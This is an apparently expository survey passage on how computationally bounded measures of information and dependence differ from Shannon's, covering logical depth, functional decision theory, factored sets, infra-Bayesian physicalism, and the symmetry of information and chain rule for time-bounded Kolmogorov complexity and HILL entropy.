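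A later version takes all programs into account. Let P(x) be the probability that a computer outputs x if coin tosses determine its program, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

With b = 10, programs that finish within t steps account for less than 1/1,024 of the probability of x. Believing that x came from a quick process is then about as hard as believing that a fair coin landed tails ten times in a row.

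A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, since the best we can do is print it directly. The second million digits of pi might be deep, but nobody has proved it.

The halting problem shows what depth adds. *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, by Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, mentions Bennett's observation that the sequence of answers to the halting problem is deep. It extends this to any sequence that can be used to compute a non-negligible set of decidable sequences within a computable time limit. We can recover the same halting answers from Omega, but Omega is random and therefore shallow. Recovering the answers from Omega requires running the programs, whereas the halting sequence gives them directly.

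Depth can also lie in the relation between two objects. Let x be a deep string and r a random string of the same length, and let y be their bitwise exclusive or. Both r and y look like coin tosses and are almost certainly shallow. Together they are deep, because their exclusive or is x, which is quick to compute from the pair. If x has a short description, r and y have high algorithmic mutual information, but they would look random and unrelated to an observer without enough time to compute x.

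Bennett says that messages need to be longer than a few thousand bits for depth to be reasonably robust, so for two theorems we have to use proofs or long lists of answers. One could then compare the running times for producing one object with and without the other. If finding the second theorem's proof from its statement takes a billion steps, but only a thousand when we have the first proof, the first proof saves nearly a billion steps. Such numbers depend on the computer more than K does. In Bennett's example, one machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate t steps of another. Depth is also uncomputable, because a string that looks random may be the output of a short program that nobody has found.

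### Causal links between single objects

In statistics, the causal Markov condition states that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables it doesn't influence tell us nothing more about it. Janzing and Schölkopf apply the same principle to single objects. For an object xⱼ, let paⱼ* be the shortest description of its direct causes and ndⱼ all the other objects that it doesn't influence. The algorithmic Markov condition is then:

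I(xⱼ : ndⱼ | paⱼ*) ≈ 0

They derive the condition from a model in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an input of its own, and these inputs share no information with each other. It follows that if two objects have significant algorithmic mutual information, either one influenced the other or something else influenced both. For example, if two texts share long passages, one author probably copied from the other or both copied from a third.

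Suppose we ask two people to write down 1,000 binary digits, and both write the digits of pi, 1100100100001111110… The match is little evidence of contact between them, because the string has a short description and so its algorithmic mutual information with the copy is small. Someone who didn't recognize the digits would think it obvious that the two had agreed on them beforehand.

This seems the right conclusion about contact, but both people computed the same number. If we knew that both had decided to write pi, we could predict every digit of one string from the other. Algorithmic mutual information leaves out this kind of dependence because the calculation they share is short.

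Agents that run the same long program are a different case. Suppose two agents run the same million-bit program without any input, and each produces a long record of its beliefs whose shortest description is that program. The records then share about a million bits of information. Janzing and Schölkopf would conclude that the programs have a common origin, such as the same developers. If we already know the program, the records share no further information. Similarly, the genomes of two unrelated people have a lot in common, but much less once we account for what all human genomes share.

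The condition doesn't help us compare beliefs with facts. Once we know which sums a calculator was given, a short program can compute the right answers, so those answers share almost no information with the calculator's display, just as in Shannon's theory. The condition doesn't help us compare two theorems either, because it concerns whoever wrote the proofs. Long passages with the same arbitrary notation suggest that one author had read the other, but not that one theorem is relevant to the other.

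Janzing and Schölkopf acknowledge that we can never be certain whether two strings are algorithmically dependent, because we may have overlooked a rule that connects them or a short program that makes their similarity insignificant. In practice, researchers use compression programs to estimate how much information genetic sequences share. A compression program that doesn't recognise pi would find about 1,000 shared bits in the two people's strings. Any estimate therefore depends on which patterns the observer can find, although the theoretical measure does not.

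## Dependence as a matter of how results are computed

Algorithmic mutual information leaves out the calculation shared by the two people who wrote out the digits of pi. Some decision theorists think a shared computation is the dependence that matters most, even if nobody is uncertain about its outcome.

### Two copies of one program

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this view with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in exactly the same way, but neither can influence the other. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and her twin's mirror them:

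| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what her own act would cause. If her twin cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × q on average, and defecting is worth $1,000 more. She therefore defects whatever q is. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

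Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose functional decision theory. An agent using it considers what would happen if the reasoning she shares with her twin led them both to cooperate or both to defect. She cooperates because they would get $1,000,000 each if both cooperated, but only $1,000 each if both defected.

Suppose the agent and her twin are two copies of one deterministic program with the same input. If one copy cooperates, the other must too, yet their choices have zero Shannon mutual information and are too short for algorithmic mutual information to be meaningful.

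Suppose a third program also cooperates, but only because its room has an odd number. Its choice matches the twins' choices today but might not tomorrow, so it seems to depend on them much less than the twins' choices depend on each other. Since all three outputs are the same, we have to look at how each program reaches its answer to capture this difference.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively" depends on that function. They give the example of two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if they differ in design and are on opposite sides of the universe. The calculators may have no common origin, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently.

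Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down what a calculator in Paris displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in either sense.

A correlation can also be reliable without being subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a defect in an artery causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking and cancer then have mutual information, but the defect does not compute anyone's decision. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a predictor studies an agent and puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. To predict the decision, she has to model the reasoning behind it.

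Functional decision theory represents this with a graph in which one node stands for the output of the agent's decision function, with arrows from it to her act and to the prediction. To evaluate an option, the agent sets this node to that option, recalculates everything the arrows lead to, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory uses the same procedure but sets the node for the agent's physical act, which has no arrow to the prediction.

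The same method works for an unreliable twin. Suppose a hardware fault might make her do the opposite of what the shared program decides, and let r be the probability that it doesn't. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × r, and defecting is worth $1,000 × r + $1,001,000 × (1 − r). Cooperating is better if r is above 0.5005.

In these examples, the degree of dependence is an ordinary probability of error. Whether two systems compute the same function is a yes-or-no question, and the theory gives no number for two systems that compute similar functions.

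The theory also doesn't explain how to find the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares take it as given and call working it out from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Setting the node to an option that the agent will not choose also means supposing that a logical fact is false. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* focuses on this difficulty.

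### Which function does a system compute?

MacAskill (2019) objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no real fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. Wolfgang Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory is wrong. Kocurek cites both critics for a different objection, that some of the theory's results are very counterintuitive.

A simple circuit with two input wires and one output wire illustrates MacAskill's point. The output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage means "true", the circuit computes "and". If high voltage means "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit computes "or", and nothing about the wires makes one reading more correct than the other.

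One could reply that the graph describes how the agent sees her situation, and that the facts don't uniquely determine her probabilities either. This makes the theory usable, but it means that dependence is no longer independent of what anyone thinks. Two agents could disagree about whether a predictor computes their decision function without either being wrong.

Another reply is to do without the function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they mention a function only to simplify the exposition, and that they take no position on whether such abstract objects exist. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the outputs of the twins' algorithms as "subjunctively interdependent". Two circuits of the same design agree under either reading of the voltages, as long as we read both the same way. This reply works for exact copies but not for a person and a predictor's notes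 about her, because we have to decide which marks on the paper correspond to which of her thoughts. If we allow any correspondence, however contrived, almost any system counts as computing almost anything.

*Notes on Can you control the past* argues that if many systems run your algorithm, there is no further fact about which of them is you. That may be right, but it assumes we can already tell which systems run the algorithm.

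### A distance between programs

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant have suggested that an agent's control over similar agents should fall off sharply as the similarity decreases, but asked how this would work. *Logical Correlation*, a forum post by niplav, opens with a warning about "premature formalization" and then tries to answer them with a formula.

The post treats a program as its code plus a record of its memory after every step. The memory is a tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and the final tape is the output. niplav wants a number for any two programs, with smaller numbers for more closely related ones, and lists these desired properties:

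- A program's distance from itself is zero.
- The distance from p to q equals the distance from q to p.
- Different programs have a positive distance, though niplav is willing to drop this.
- Going from p to r by way of q is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).
- Programs with similar outputs are closer than programs with very different outputs.

The first formula is:

distance(p, q) = d(output of p, output of q) + 1 − exp(−Σ γᵏ d(pₖ, qₖ))

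Here d measures the difference between two tapes, such as the number of cells in which they differ, and pₖ is p's tape k steps before the end. The sum runs back to the start of the shorter program. The discount factor γ, which we can take to be below 1, gives less weight to earlier steps. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two programs have the same output, but their tapes differ in one cell one step before the end, in two cells a step earlier, and at no other step. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the distance is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

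The part that compares the steps is always below 1, so any difference in output outweighs it. niplav has doubts about this weighting. Suppose q reaches the same output as p by a completely different method, while r runs p and then flips every bit of the output. If p is a decision algorithm, it seems to have far more control over r's output than over q's. But with eight-bit outputs, q is less than 1 away from p and r is at least 8 away. A program that prints eight random bits would differ from p in only four output bits on average, so the formula ranks r as less closely related to p than random noise.

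One commenter attributes the problem to the fact that a distance has no sign. Statistical correlation can be positive, negative or zero, and the correlation of A with "not B" is the negative of its correlation with B. With a distance, programs that always disagree rank as the least related of all, below unrelated programs.

The post doesn't prove that the formula satisfies the triangle inequality, and it can fail to. Suppose program q writes a 1 on a blank tape and stops, while programs p and r first write and erase a mark, each in a different place, and then do what q does. The formula can compare q with the others only over q's single step, so q is at distance zero from both, although p and r are a positive distance apart. niplav suggests an optional penalty for programs of different lengths, which would rule out this example.

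The post itself describes other failures. Swapping left and right throughout a program gives essentially the same program, but the formula treats the two as very different. It also compares the tapes regardless of which cells influence the result.

### Comparing influence

niplav's second formula compares influence directly, using a method from game theory for sharing credit among the members of a team. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that player joins, over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the cells of the tape at a given step, and a cell joins by flipping its bit before the program continues. The result is one chosen bit of the output. Each step then has a list of values, one for each cell, and the formula compares the lists of the two programs step by step. To recognise mirror images, it may first rearrange the cells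 of one program, in the same way at every step, to get the best match.

Suppose that a tape has two relevant cells, both holding 0, and that the rest of the program combines them into one output bit:

| Rest of the program | Value of first cell | Value of second cell |
|---|---|---|
| And | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Or | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 0 |
| Always output 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the exclusive or, the first cell to flip changes the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes it back, so each cell's average contribution is zero. At this step, the method can't distinguish a program that relies on both cells from one that ignores them. Later steps may reveal the difference, but the method can easily miss influence that depends on combinations of cells.

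niplav is also unhappy with the rearrangements, because they can make quite dissimilar programs match. Allowing only those that need few swaps would exclude the mirror image, since reversing 100 cells takes 50 swaps. And if one program computes the left half of its output first and another computes the right half first, the formula still treats them as very different, however similar their methods. niplav knows of no fix for this without "even more ugly hacks".

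### Mutual information between tape histories

The post also considers starting the programs from many different tapes and calculating the mutual information between their histories. niplav finds this simple and beautiful but dislikes that it needs many runs and that it needs varying inputs, whereas niplav would like to compare two fixed programs. The post leaves open that this mutual information could be the right definition.

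Mutual information handles mirror images and changes of order well, because relabelling a history doesn't change how much information it gives about the other. But we also have to decide how the two starting tapes are related. If we choose them independently, the histories share 0 bits, even when the programs are identical. If both programs start from the same random 100-bit tape, each history includes that tape, so the histories share 100 bits whatever the programs do.

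The mutual information between two programs' outputs is the same whether the programs use one method or two, so it leaves out what niplav wanted to measure. Suppose that two programs answer the same random yes-or-no questions, that each says yes half the time, and that they agree on 90% of the questions. Their outputs share about 0.53 bits per question, whatever methods they use. They would share the same amount if they agreed on only 10%, because we could predict one program's answers from the other's equally well.

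Other commenters question the aim of the post. One argues that programs almost never control each other, and that they coordinate by both following a third program, which works like a contract. This third program is close to the shared node in functional decision theory. Another commenter suggests measuring how long a program must be, or how long it must run, to compute one program's output from the other's. That commenter recognises that this measure ignores how the two programs work unless we add their intermediate steps.

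### Factorisations

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) looks for the independent choices that determine each quantity. Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs, which functional decision theory borrows, instead starts from a list of variables chosen in advance. Garrabrant wanted to consider every variable definable on a set of possibilities. Many of these are deterministic functions of each other, and Pearl's methods handle such variables badly.

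A factorisation of a set is a collection of ways to divide it, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. Each factor must have at least two parts. For example, the possible results of two coin tosses are {00, 01, 10, 11}. One factor can divide this set by the result of the first toss and another by the result of the second, since the two results together pick out exactly one element.

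Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, restate the theory in terms of random variables. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal, or structurally independent, if their histories have no factor in common. With the two coins as factors:

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| First coin | {first} |
| Second coin | {second} |
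| Exclusive or of the coins | {first, second} |
| A constant | { } |

The coins are orthogonal to each other, but neither is orthogonal to their exclusive or. Shannon's measure gives a different answer for fair coins, since the first coin then has zero mutual information with the exclusive or. This zero depends on the second coin being exactly fair. If it lands 0 with probability 0.51, the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits, and with probability 0.9 it is about 0.53 bits. (Garrabrant and colleagues make the first coin unfair in their version of this example, but that alone would leave the mutual information at zero.)

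Their main theorem explains the difference. Two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Checking only those distributions close to a given one is enough. Orthogonality therefore doesn't depend on anyone's particular probabilities. It also agrees with TsviBT's view that one hard bit should count as informative about an XOR that includes it.

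### Variables that determine each other

Garrabrant and colleagues show what goes wrong with causal graphs using an average and a noisy measurement of it. Three coins make a smaller version. Let A, B and N be coins that show 0 or 1, let Y = A + B, and let Z = Y + N. Two facts about these variables are obvious:

- If we know Y, then A and B tell us nothing more about Z.
- If we know A and B, then Y tells us nothing more about Z.

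The natural graph has arrows from A and B to Y and from Y to Z. It represents the first fact but not the second, because the arrow from Y to Z makes Y and Z count as dependent even when we know A and B. No other graph can represent both facts, because under the rules for reading independence from graphs, the two facts would imply that Z is independent of A, B and Y altogether, which is false.

Histories represent both facts. When we learn something, we recalculate each history from the possibilities that remain, including any factors that the new information links to those already in it. Given that Y is 1, A and B must differ, so the history of A becomes {A, B}. The history of Z is {N}, so the two histories share no factors and A is orthogonal to Z. If we know A and B instead, Y can't vary, so its history is empty and Y is orthogonal to Z.

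This last step is a problem for logical facts. A digit of pi has only one possible value, so its history is always empty and it is orthogonal to everything, just as it has zero mutual information with everything in Shannon's theory. To avoid this result, we have to include possibilities in which the digit is different.

If we allow this, factorisations describe the twins well. One factor is the output of the shared program, and two others are faults in the two machines. The history of each choice contains the shared output, so the choices are dependent. The output of the program that relies on its room number has a separate history, even when all three answers match. Similarly, if one theorem follows from a lemma L and a result M, and another follows from L and a different result N, both theorems' histories contain L.

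But we chose those factors ourselves. Garrabrant lists four factorisations of a set with four elements. One uses a single factor that separates all the elements. If we label the elements as the results of two coin flips, the other three use the first and second flips, the first flip and the exclusive or of the two flips, or the second flip and the exclusive or. Choosing the first flip and the exclusive or as factors makes them orthogonal, and the second flip then depends on both. A set with eight elements has 1,681 factorisations.

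Garrabrant aims to infer how variables are related from a probability distribution, without choosing the variables in advance. This makes sense when the distribution describes data. For a single logical fact, the only informative distribution describes some reasoner's uncertainty, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

Orthogonality also either holds or fails, with no degrees in between. Counting the factors that two histories share would not give a stable measure of dependence, because we can often split a factor. For example, two factors with two values each can describe the same possibilities as one factor with four values, but the count would be 2 instead of 1.

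### Which computations a universe runs

Functional decision theory leaves open how to tell whether the physical world runs a given program, and Kosoy and Appel address this question in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They want an agent to be able to find itself in the universe by working out where its own code runs. The theory is highly technical, and the main results so far concern finite sets of programs and physical states.

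An agent in this theory has joint beliefs about the outputs of all programs and the state of the physical world. It represents these beliefs as a set of probability distributions, without assigning probabilities to which one is right. An operation called the bridge transform then adds a third item, the set α of possible assignments of outputs to programs that the physical facts do not distinguish from the actual assignment. If a program has the same output throughout α, the universe runs that program.

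To see how the transform finds α, suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is on exactly when the output is 1. The agent's beliefs allow "output 1, lamp on" and "output 0, lamp off". In the first case, we test whether α could contain both outputs by changing the output to 0 while leaving the lamp on. The agent's beliefs rule out the result, so α contains only 1 and the universe runs the program. If the lamp were on whatever the output, the agent's beliefs would allow the changed case, so α could contain both outputs and the program might not be running.

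When the lamp is unreliable, the transform gives a lower bound on the probability that the universe runs the program. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program's output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that the universe then runs the program with probability at least 0.7.

The theory never gives an upper limit below 1 on the probability that a program is running, because a more detailed description of the physical state can always reveal further computations. Suppose a hidden fair coin determines whether the lamp shows the output or its opposite. The lamp is then on half the time for either output, so the total variation is 0. But if we add the coin to our description of the physical state, the lamp and the coin together reveal the output, and the total variation is 1.

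To fit the one-sided limits, an agent's preferences must never rank a universe lower for running more computations, other things being equal. The destruction of the universe is then always the worst outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. In the discussion of the post, one of the theory's creators calls this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and has no solution that avoids a strange philosophical commitment.

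The set α can also represent dependence between programs. Suppose two programs each output 0 or 1, and α contains only the assignments 00 and 11. The physical facts then determine that the outputs match, but not what either output is.

Kosoy and Appel's approach partly answers MacAskill. We can determine whether a circuit runs a program by asking whether the circuit would behave differently if the program's output were different, without having to decide what a high voltage means. But the agent's beliefs must already describe how the physical world varies with the outputs of programs, so the theory assumes much of what MacAskill doubts.

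According to the discussion, asking whether the universe runs a program is meaningful only if the agent is uncertain about the program's output and assigns no probabilities to it. If the agent already knows that 2 + 2 = 4, its beliefs rule out every other answer, so α can contain only assignments in which the answer is 4. The universe then counts as running the sum, even if nothing in it could add.

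## Which of Shannon's laws survive limited computation

Shannon's mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it obeys the chain rule and the data processing inequality. Most measures that limit the observer's computing time break at least one of these laws. Which laws they break depends partly on the cryptographic question of whether one-way functions exist.

### Symmetry between input and output

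A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product. This difficulty makes no difference in Shannon's theory, where the primes and their product carry full information about each other because each determines the other.

Usable information is not symmetric in such cases, as Xu and colleagues point out. Suppose f is a one-way function that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings and never gives two inputs the same output. Let X be a random input and Y = f(X). A polynomial-time observer who is given X can compute Y exactly and gains n bits of information about Y, but one who is given Y cannot invert f and gains less about X.

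How much less depends on f. For example, f could copy half of X into its output and scramble only the other half. Cryptographers use a hard-core bit, B, when they need something that Y hides completely. B is quick to compute from X, but no fast algorithm can guess it from Y noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed in 1989 that a small change to any one-way function gives it such a bit. B is then the parity of a random selection of X's bits, and the changed function's output includes which bits were selected.

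| | Shannon information (bits) | Usable information in polynomial time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| From X to Y | n | n |
| From Y to X | n | Less than n |
| From X to B | 1 | 1 |
| From Y to B | 1 | About 0 |

TsviBT's logical information is asymmetric even without cryptography. In his exclusive-or example, Y carries 0.28 bits about Z because a predictor that knows Y can spend all its time on X. If the predictor is instead given Z and asked about Y, it gets one unit of time. That is too little to make progress on either X or Y, so its probability for Y stays at 0.5 and Z carries 0 bits about Y.

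### Symmetry for individual strings

Kolmogorov and Levin proved that Kolmogorov complexity has its own law of symmetry. For n-bit strings x and y, and up to a constant multiple of log n:

K(x,y) ≈ K(y) + K(x|y) ≈ K(x) + K(y|x)

We can always describe the pair (x, y) by describing y and then describing x with the help of y. Proving that no description of the pair is much shorter is harder, and the proof uses an exhaustive search. According to *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026), Kolmogorov suggested in the 1960s studying the same law for programs with a time limit, and speculated that it could be a test case for showing that some tasks require exhaustive search.

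Two papers from the 1990s, Mocas and Longpre (1993), in *Symmetry of information and one-way functions*, and Longpré and Watanabe (1995), in *On Symmetry of Information and Polynomial Time Invertibility*, showed that if the law holds for time-bounded complexity, one-way functions do not exist. Oliveira (2026), in *Asymmetry of Information, Cryptography, and Complexity Lower Bounds*, gives a short version of the argument for a function f that never repeats an output:

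1. Choose a random n-bit string x and let y = f(x). Both strings are random, so each almost certainly has a complexity of about n bits.
2. The pair also has a complexity of about n bits, because a fast program can compute y from x.
3. If symmetry holds with an error of at most e bits, the complexity of x given y is at most about n − n + e = e bits.
4. We can therefore recover x from y by trying all programs of about e bits, which takes about 2ᵉ steps.

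With an error of 20 bits, there are only about a million programs to try. If the error is c log₂ n bits, the search takes about nᶜ steps, which is polynomial, so f is not one-way.

Longpré and Watanabe also proved that time-bounded symmetry holds if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The two results left open whether symmetry holds if P differs from NP but one-way functions do not exist.

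Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, found an exact equivalence by asking for symmetry only on average. They also let programs use a shared random string. They define pKᵗ(x) as the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of the random strings w of length t, some program of at most k bits prints x within t steps when given w. The following two statements are then equivalent:

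- Infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist. (These functions are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not at all of them.)
- For every family of distributions over pairs of n-bit strings that a polynomial-time program can sample, and for every polynomial q, there is a polynomial p with the following property. For every computable time limit t(n) ≥ p(n) and all large enough n, a sampled pair satisfies pKᵗ(x,y) ≥ pKᵗ(x|y) + pKᵗ(y) − log₂ t(n) with probability at least 1 − 1/q(n).

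The equivalence needs no unproved assumption. It also holds for the ordinary time-bounded complexity Kᵗ under a standard assumption, roughly that fast programs don't need randomness. In *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima later proved a similar result for programs that toss their own coins.

To see why symmetry returns without one-way functions, suppose that about 1,000 values of x are equally likely once we know y. An unlimited observer needs 10 bits to identify x, because it can list the candidates and use the bits as x's position in the list. A fast program may be unable to list them, but we can give it a random fingerprint of x that is slightly longer than 10 bits. Finding a likely x that matches both y and the fingerprint means inverting a fast function. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast program can do this for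 most pairs of x and y.

### Failures that need no cryptographic assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so we can't conclude from these equivalences whether symmetry fails. Levin proposed another measure, the smallest possible sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that symmetry fails for this measure when programs are deterministic.

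Hu and colleagues extended this to randomised programs in February 2026. They define rKt(x) as the smallest total for a program that prints x with probability at least 2/3. For every constant c, there are infinitely many lengths n with n-bit strings x and y for which

rKt(x|y) > rKt(x,y) − rKt(y) + (log n)ᶜ

The proof uses the fact that symmetry would let us work out the complexity of a long string from the complexities of its parts. This would give a fairly fast algorithm for estimating rKt, but Oliveira proved in 2019 that no such algorithm exists.

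To show that one-way functions exist, one fast program must produce many asymmetric pairs, with an error that eventually exceeds every multiple of log n. For any chosen multiple, Hu and colleagues construct a program that produces enough such pairs at infinitely many lengths, but they need a different program for each multiple, so their result does not show that one-way functions exist.

Symmetry of information survives limits on memory better than limits on time. Longpré proved in 1986 that it holds for programs with limited memory, which makes sense because an exhaustive search can reuse the same memory for each candidate. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (2025) proves a related law for programs that predict a string bit by bit.

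Symmetry also holds on average if programs can both use randomness and guess, as Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Synergies Between Complexity Theory and Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity*. A guessing program counts as printing x if every guess leads to x or an error message, and at least one leads to x. One-way functions are not an obstacle here, because such a program can guess an input and check whether f produces y from it. It is not known whether symmetry holds for every pair of strings in this setting. Goldberg and colleagues show that if it does, some propositional tautologies have no short proofs, even if the proof checker can use random numbers.

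### The chain rule

Shannon's chain rule says that the uncertainty about a pair is the same whichever part we learn first:

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

For the one-way function above, a polynomial-time observer who predicts X and then Y has n bits of uncertainty about X and none about Y. One who predicts Y first has n bits of uncertainty about Y, plus whatever remains about X. The totals differ, so they cannot both be the uncertainty about the pair. Finzi and colleagues give the more familiar example of language models, which learn English text better from left to right than in reverse.

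A weaker consequence of the chain rule might seem safer. In Shannon's theory, a message A that is |A| bits long cannot lower our uncertainty about X by more than |A| bits on average, even if we already know some other quantity Z:

H(X|Z,A) ≥ H(X|Z) − |A|

*A Counterexample to the Chain Rule for Conditional HILL Entropy* (Krenn, Pietrzak and colleagues, 2014) shows that the chain rule can fail as badly as possible for computational entropy. HILL entropy is named after Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby, who proposed the measure it is based on. X has at least k bits of HILL entropy given Z if no efficient test can distinguish X from a source whose value can be guessed from Z with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, even with unlimited computation.

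The counterexample uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Each contains a bit that no efficient observer can read from outside, but whoever sealed the envelope can open it to prove which bit is inside. Suppose we choose a bit A by tossing a coin and prepare 300 envelopes, 200 containing A and 100 containing the opposite bit. Let Z be the sorted list of sealed envelopes, and let X be the information that opens the 100 envelopes containing the opposite bit.

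Someone who sees Z but not A cannot efficiently distinguish X from the information that opens a random 100 of the 200 majority envelopes. In either case, 100 envelopes open, all containing the same bit, and the rest stay sealed. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 envelopes from 200, so X has at least 100 bits of HILL entropy given Z. But someone who also knows A can check whether an answer opens 100 envelopes that contain the opposite bit, and X is the only answer that passes. Learning the single bit A therefore reduces the HILL entropy of X to at most 1 bit, a drop of at least 99 bits.

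For large numbers of envelopes, Krenn and colleagues prove this under two different assumptions:

- If there are one-way functions that never repeat an output and are secure even against algorithms with separate advice for each input length, a fast program can sample X, Z and A, and the counterexample works at every large enough size.
- If NP is not contained in P/poly, a counterexample still exists, but there may be no fast way to sample it, and it may work only at infinitely many sizes. This assumption says that, for some problems with quickly checkable solutions, no family of circuits of polynomial size can solve them.

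Some such assumption is unavoidable. Krenn and colleagues show that a counterexample that can be sampled quickly would imply that one-way functions exist, though not necessarily ones that give different outputs for different inputs.

Knowing A helps an observer recognise X but not find it, because they would still have to open the envelopes. The rule therefore still holds for unpredictability entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess X. An observer who doesn't know A can guess it by tossing a coin and will be right half the time, so learning A at most doubles their chance of guessing X, which lowers the entropy by at most 1 bit. Krenn and colleagues also prove the rule for Yao entropy, which measures how far an efficient algorithm can compress X.

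The rule also holds for HILL entropy if there is no Z, but the guarantee covers only smaller tests, whose size shrinks exponentially with the length of A. The rule is useful for a message of a few bits but not for the 128-bit seed of a pseudorandom generator. Learning that seed lowers the computational entropy of a million-bit output by about a million bits.

### The data processing inequality

Usable information does not obey this law, as in the example of the army's encrypted message. Xu and colleagues argue that the law is right for communication but less appropriate for machine learning. A photograph's pixels carry at least as much Shannon information about whether it shows a cat as any features computed from them. By that measure, extracting features with a neural network gains nothing, even though a simple classifier may do far better with the features than with the pixels.

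The case is even stronger for logical facts. One of Finzi and colleagues' examples of what the law seems to rule out is mathematicians deriving new knowledge from axioms. A proof processes its premises, so any measure that fully obeyed the law would assign proofs no value, which is the scandal of deduction again.

A restricted version of the law does survive. Let g be a way of processing X, and suppose that whenever the family V contains a model f, it also contains the model that applies g to its input and then uses f. Then:

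I_V(g(X)→Y) ≤ I_V(X→Y)

If the observer can compute g as part of its prediction, it can make any prediction from X that it could make from g(X). Processing X therefore adds usable information only if the observer could not have done that processing as part of its prediction. The linear family includes rescaling but not squaring, which is why squaring X could raise R² from 0 to 1.

The full law is still valuable for secrecy. If a message carries 0 bits of Shannon information about a secret, nobody can recover the secret from it by any method. If it carries 0 bits of usable information, we know only that the observers in V cannot recover the secret. That may be little protection, since a network outside V recovered the hidden gender data in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

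### Expected and actual gains

As Scarlett's example of a rare value showed, a single observation can increase uncertainty even though mutual information is never negative. In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis traces confusion about this to two uses of "information gain". Information theorists usually mean the average over all results, while cognitive scientists often mean the gain from one result. The statistician Dennis Lindley had distinguished the two in 1956, when he proved that the average gain from an experiment is never negative.

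Suppose a mathematician is 90% sure of a conjecture and plans a numerical check. She expects the check to be favourable with probability 0.9 if the conjecture is true and 0.1 if it is false. Before the check, the entropy of her belief about the conjecture is about 0.47 bits.

| Result of the check | Her probability of this result | Her confidence afterwards | Drop in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
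| Favourable | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Unfavourable | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.53 |

The expected drop, calculated with her own probabilities, is 0.82 × 0.37 − 0.18 × 0.53, or about 0.21 bits. Gureckis points out that the average drop over results that actually occur can be negative if a person's initial beliefs are poor enough. For instance, if she repeatedly faced conjectures like this one and half of the checks were unfavourable, her entropy would rise by about 0.08 bits on average.

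If the conjecture is false, the unfavourable result brings her closer to the truth even though it raises her entropy. With a logical fact, only one result of the check was possible, so the expected gain is what she could reasonably hope for, not an average over many trials.

Optional ignorance keeps usable information non-negative on average, but it can be negative in an individual case, since a particular input may mislead a model that predicts well on average. TsviBT's logical information can be negative even on average. In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner's present probability is the average of the probabilities it expects to have after learning X, but a predictor need not satisfy this. Its probability for an output could fall from 0.8 to 0.5 whichever result we add for X, perhaps because reading a longer list uses up time. Its entropy would then rise by 0.28 bits in every case.

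### Are these measures still mutual information?

The table summarises which laws hold for each measure. For HILL entropy, information means the drop in entropy from learning something.

| Measure | Symmetry | Chain rule | Data processing inequality | Non-negative on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon mutual information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic mutual information | Up to a logarithmic term | Up to a logarithmic term | Up to a constant | Up to a constant |
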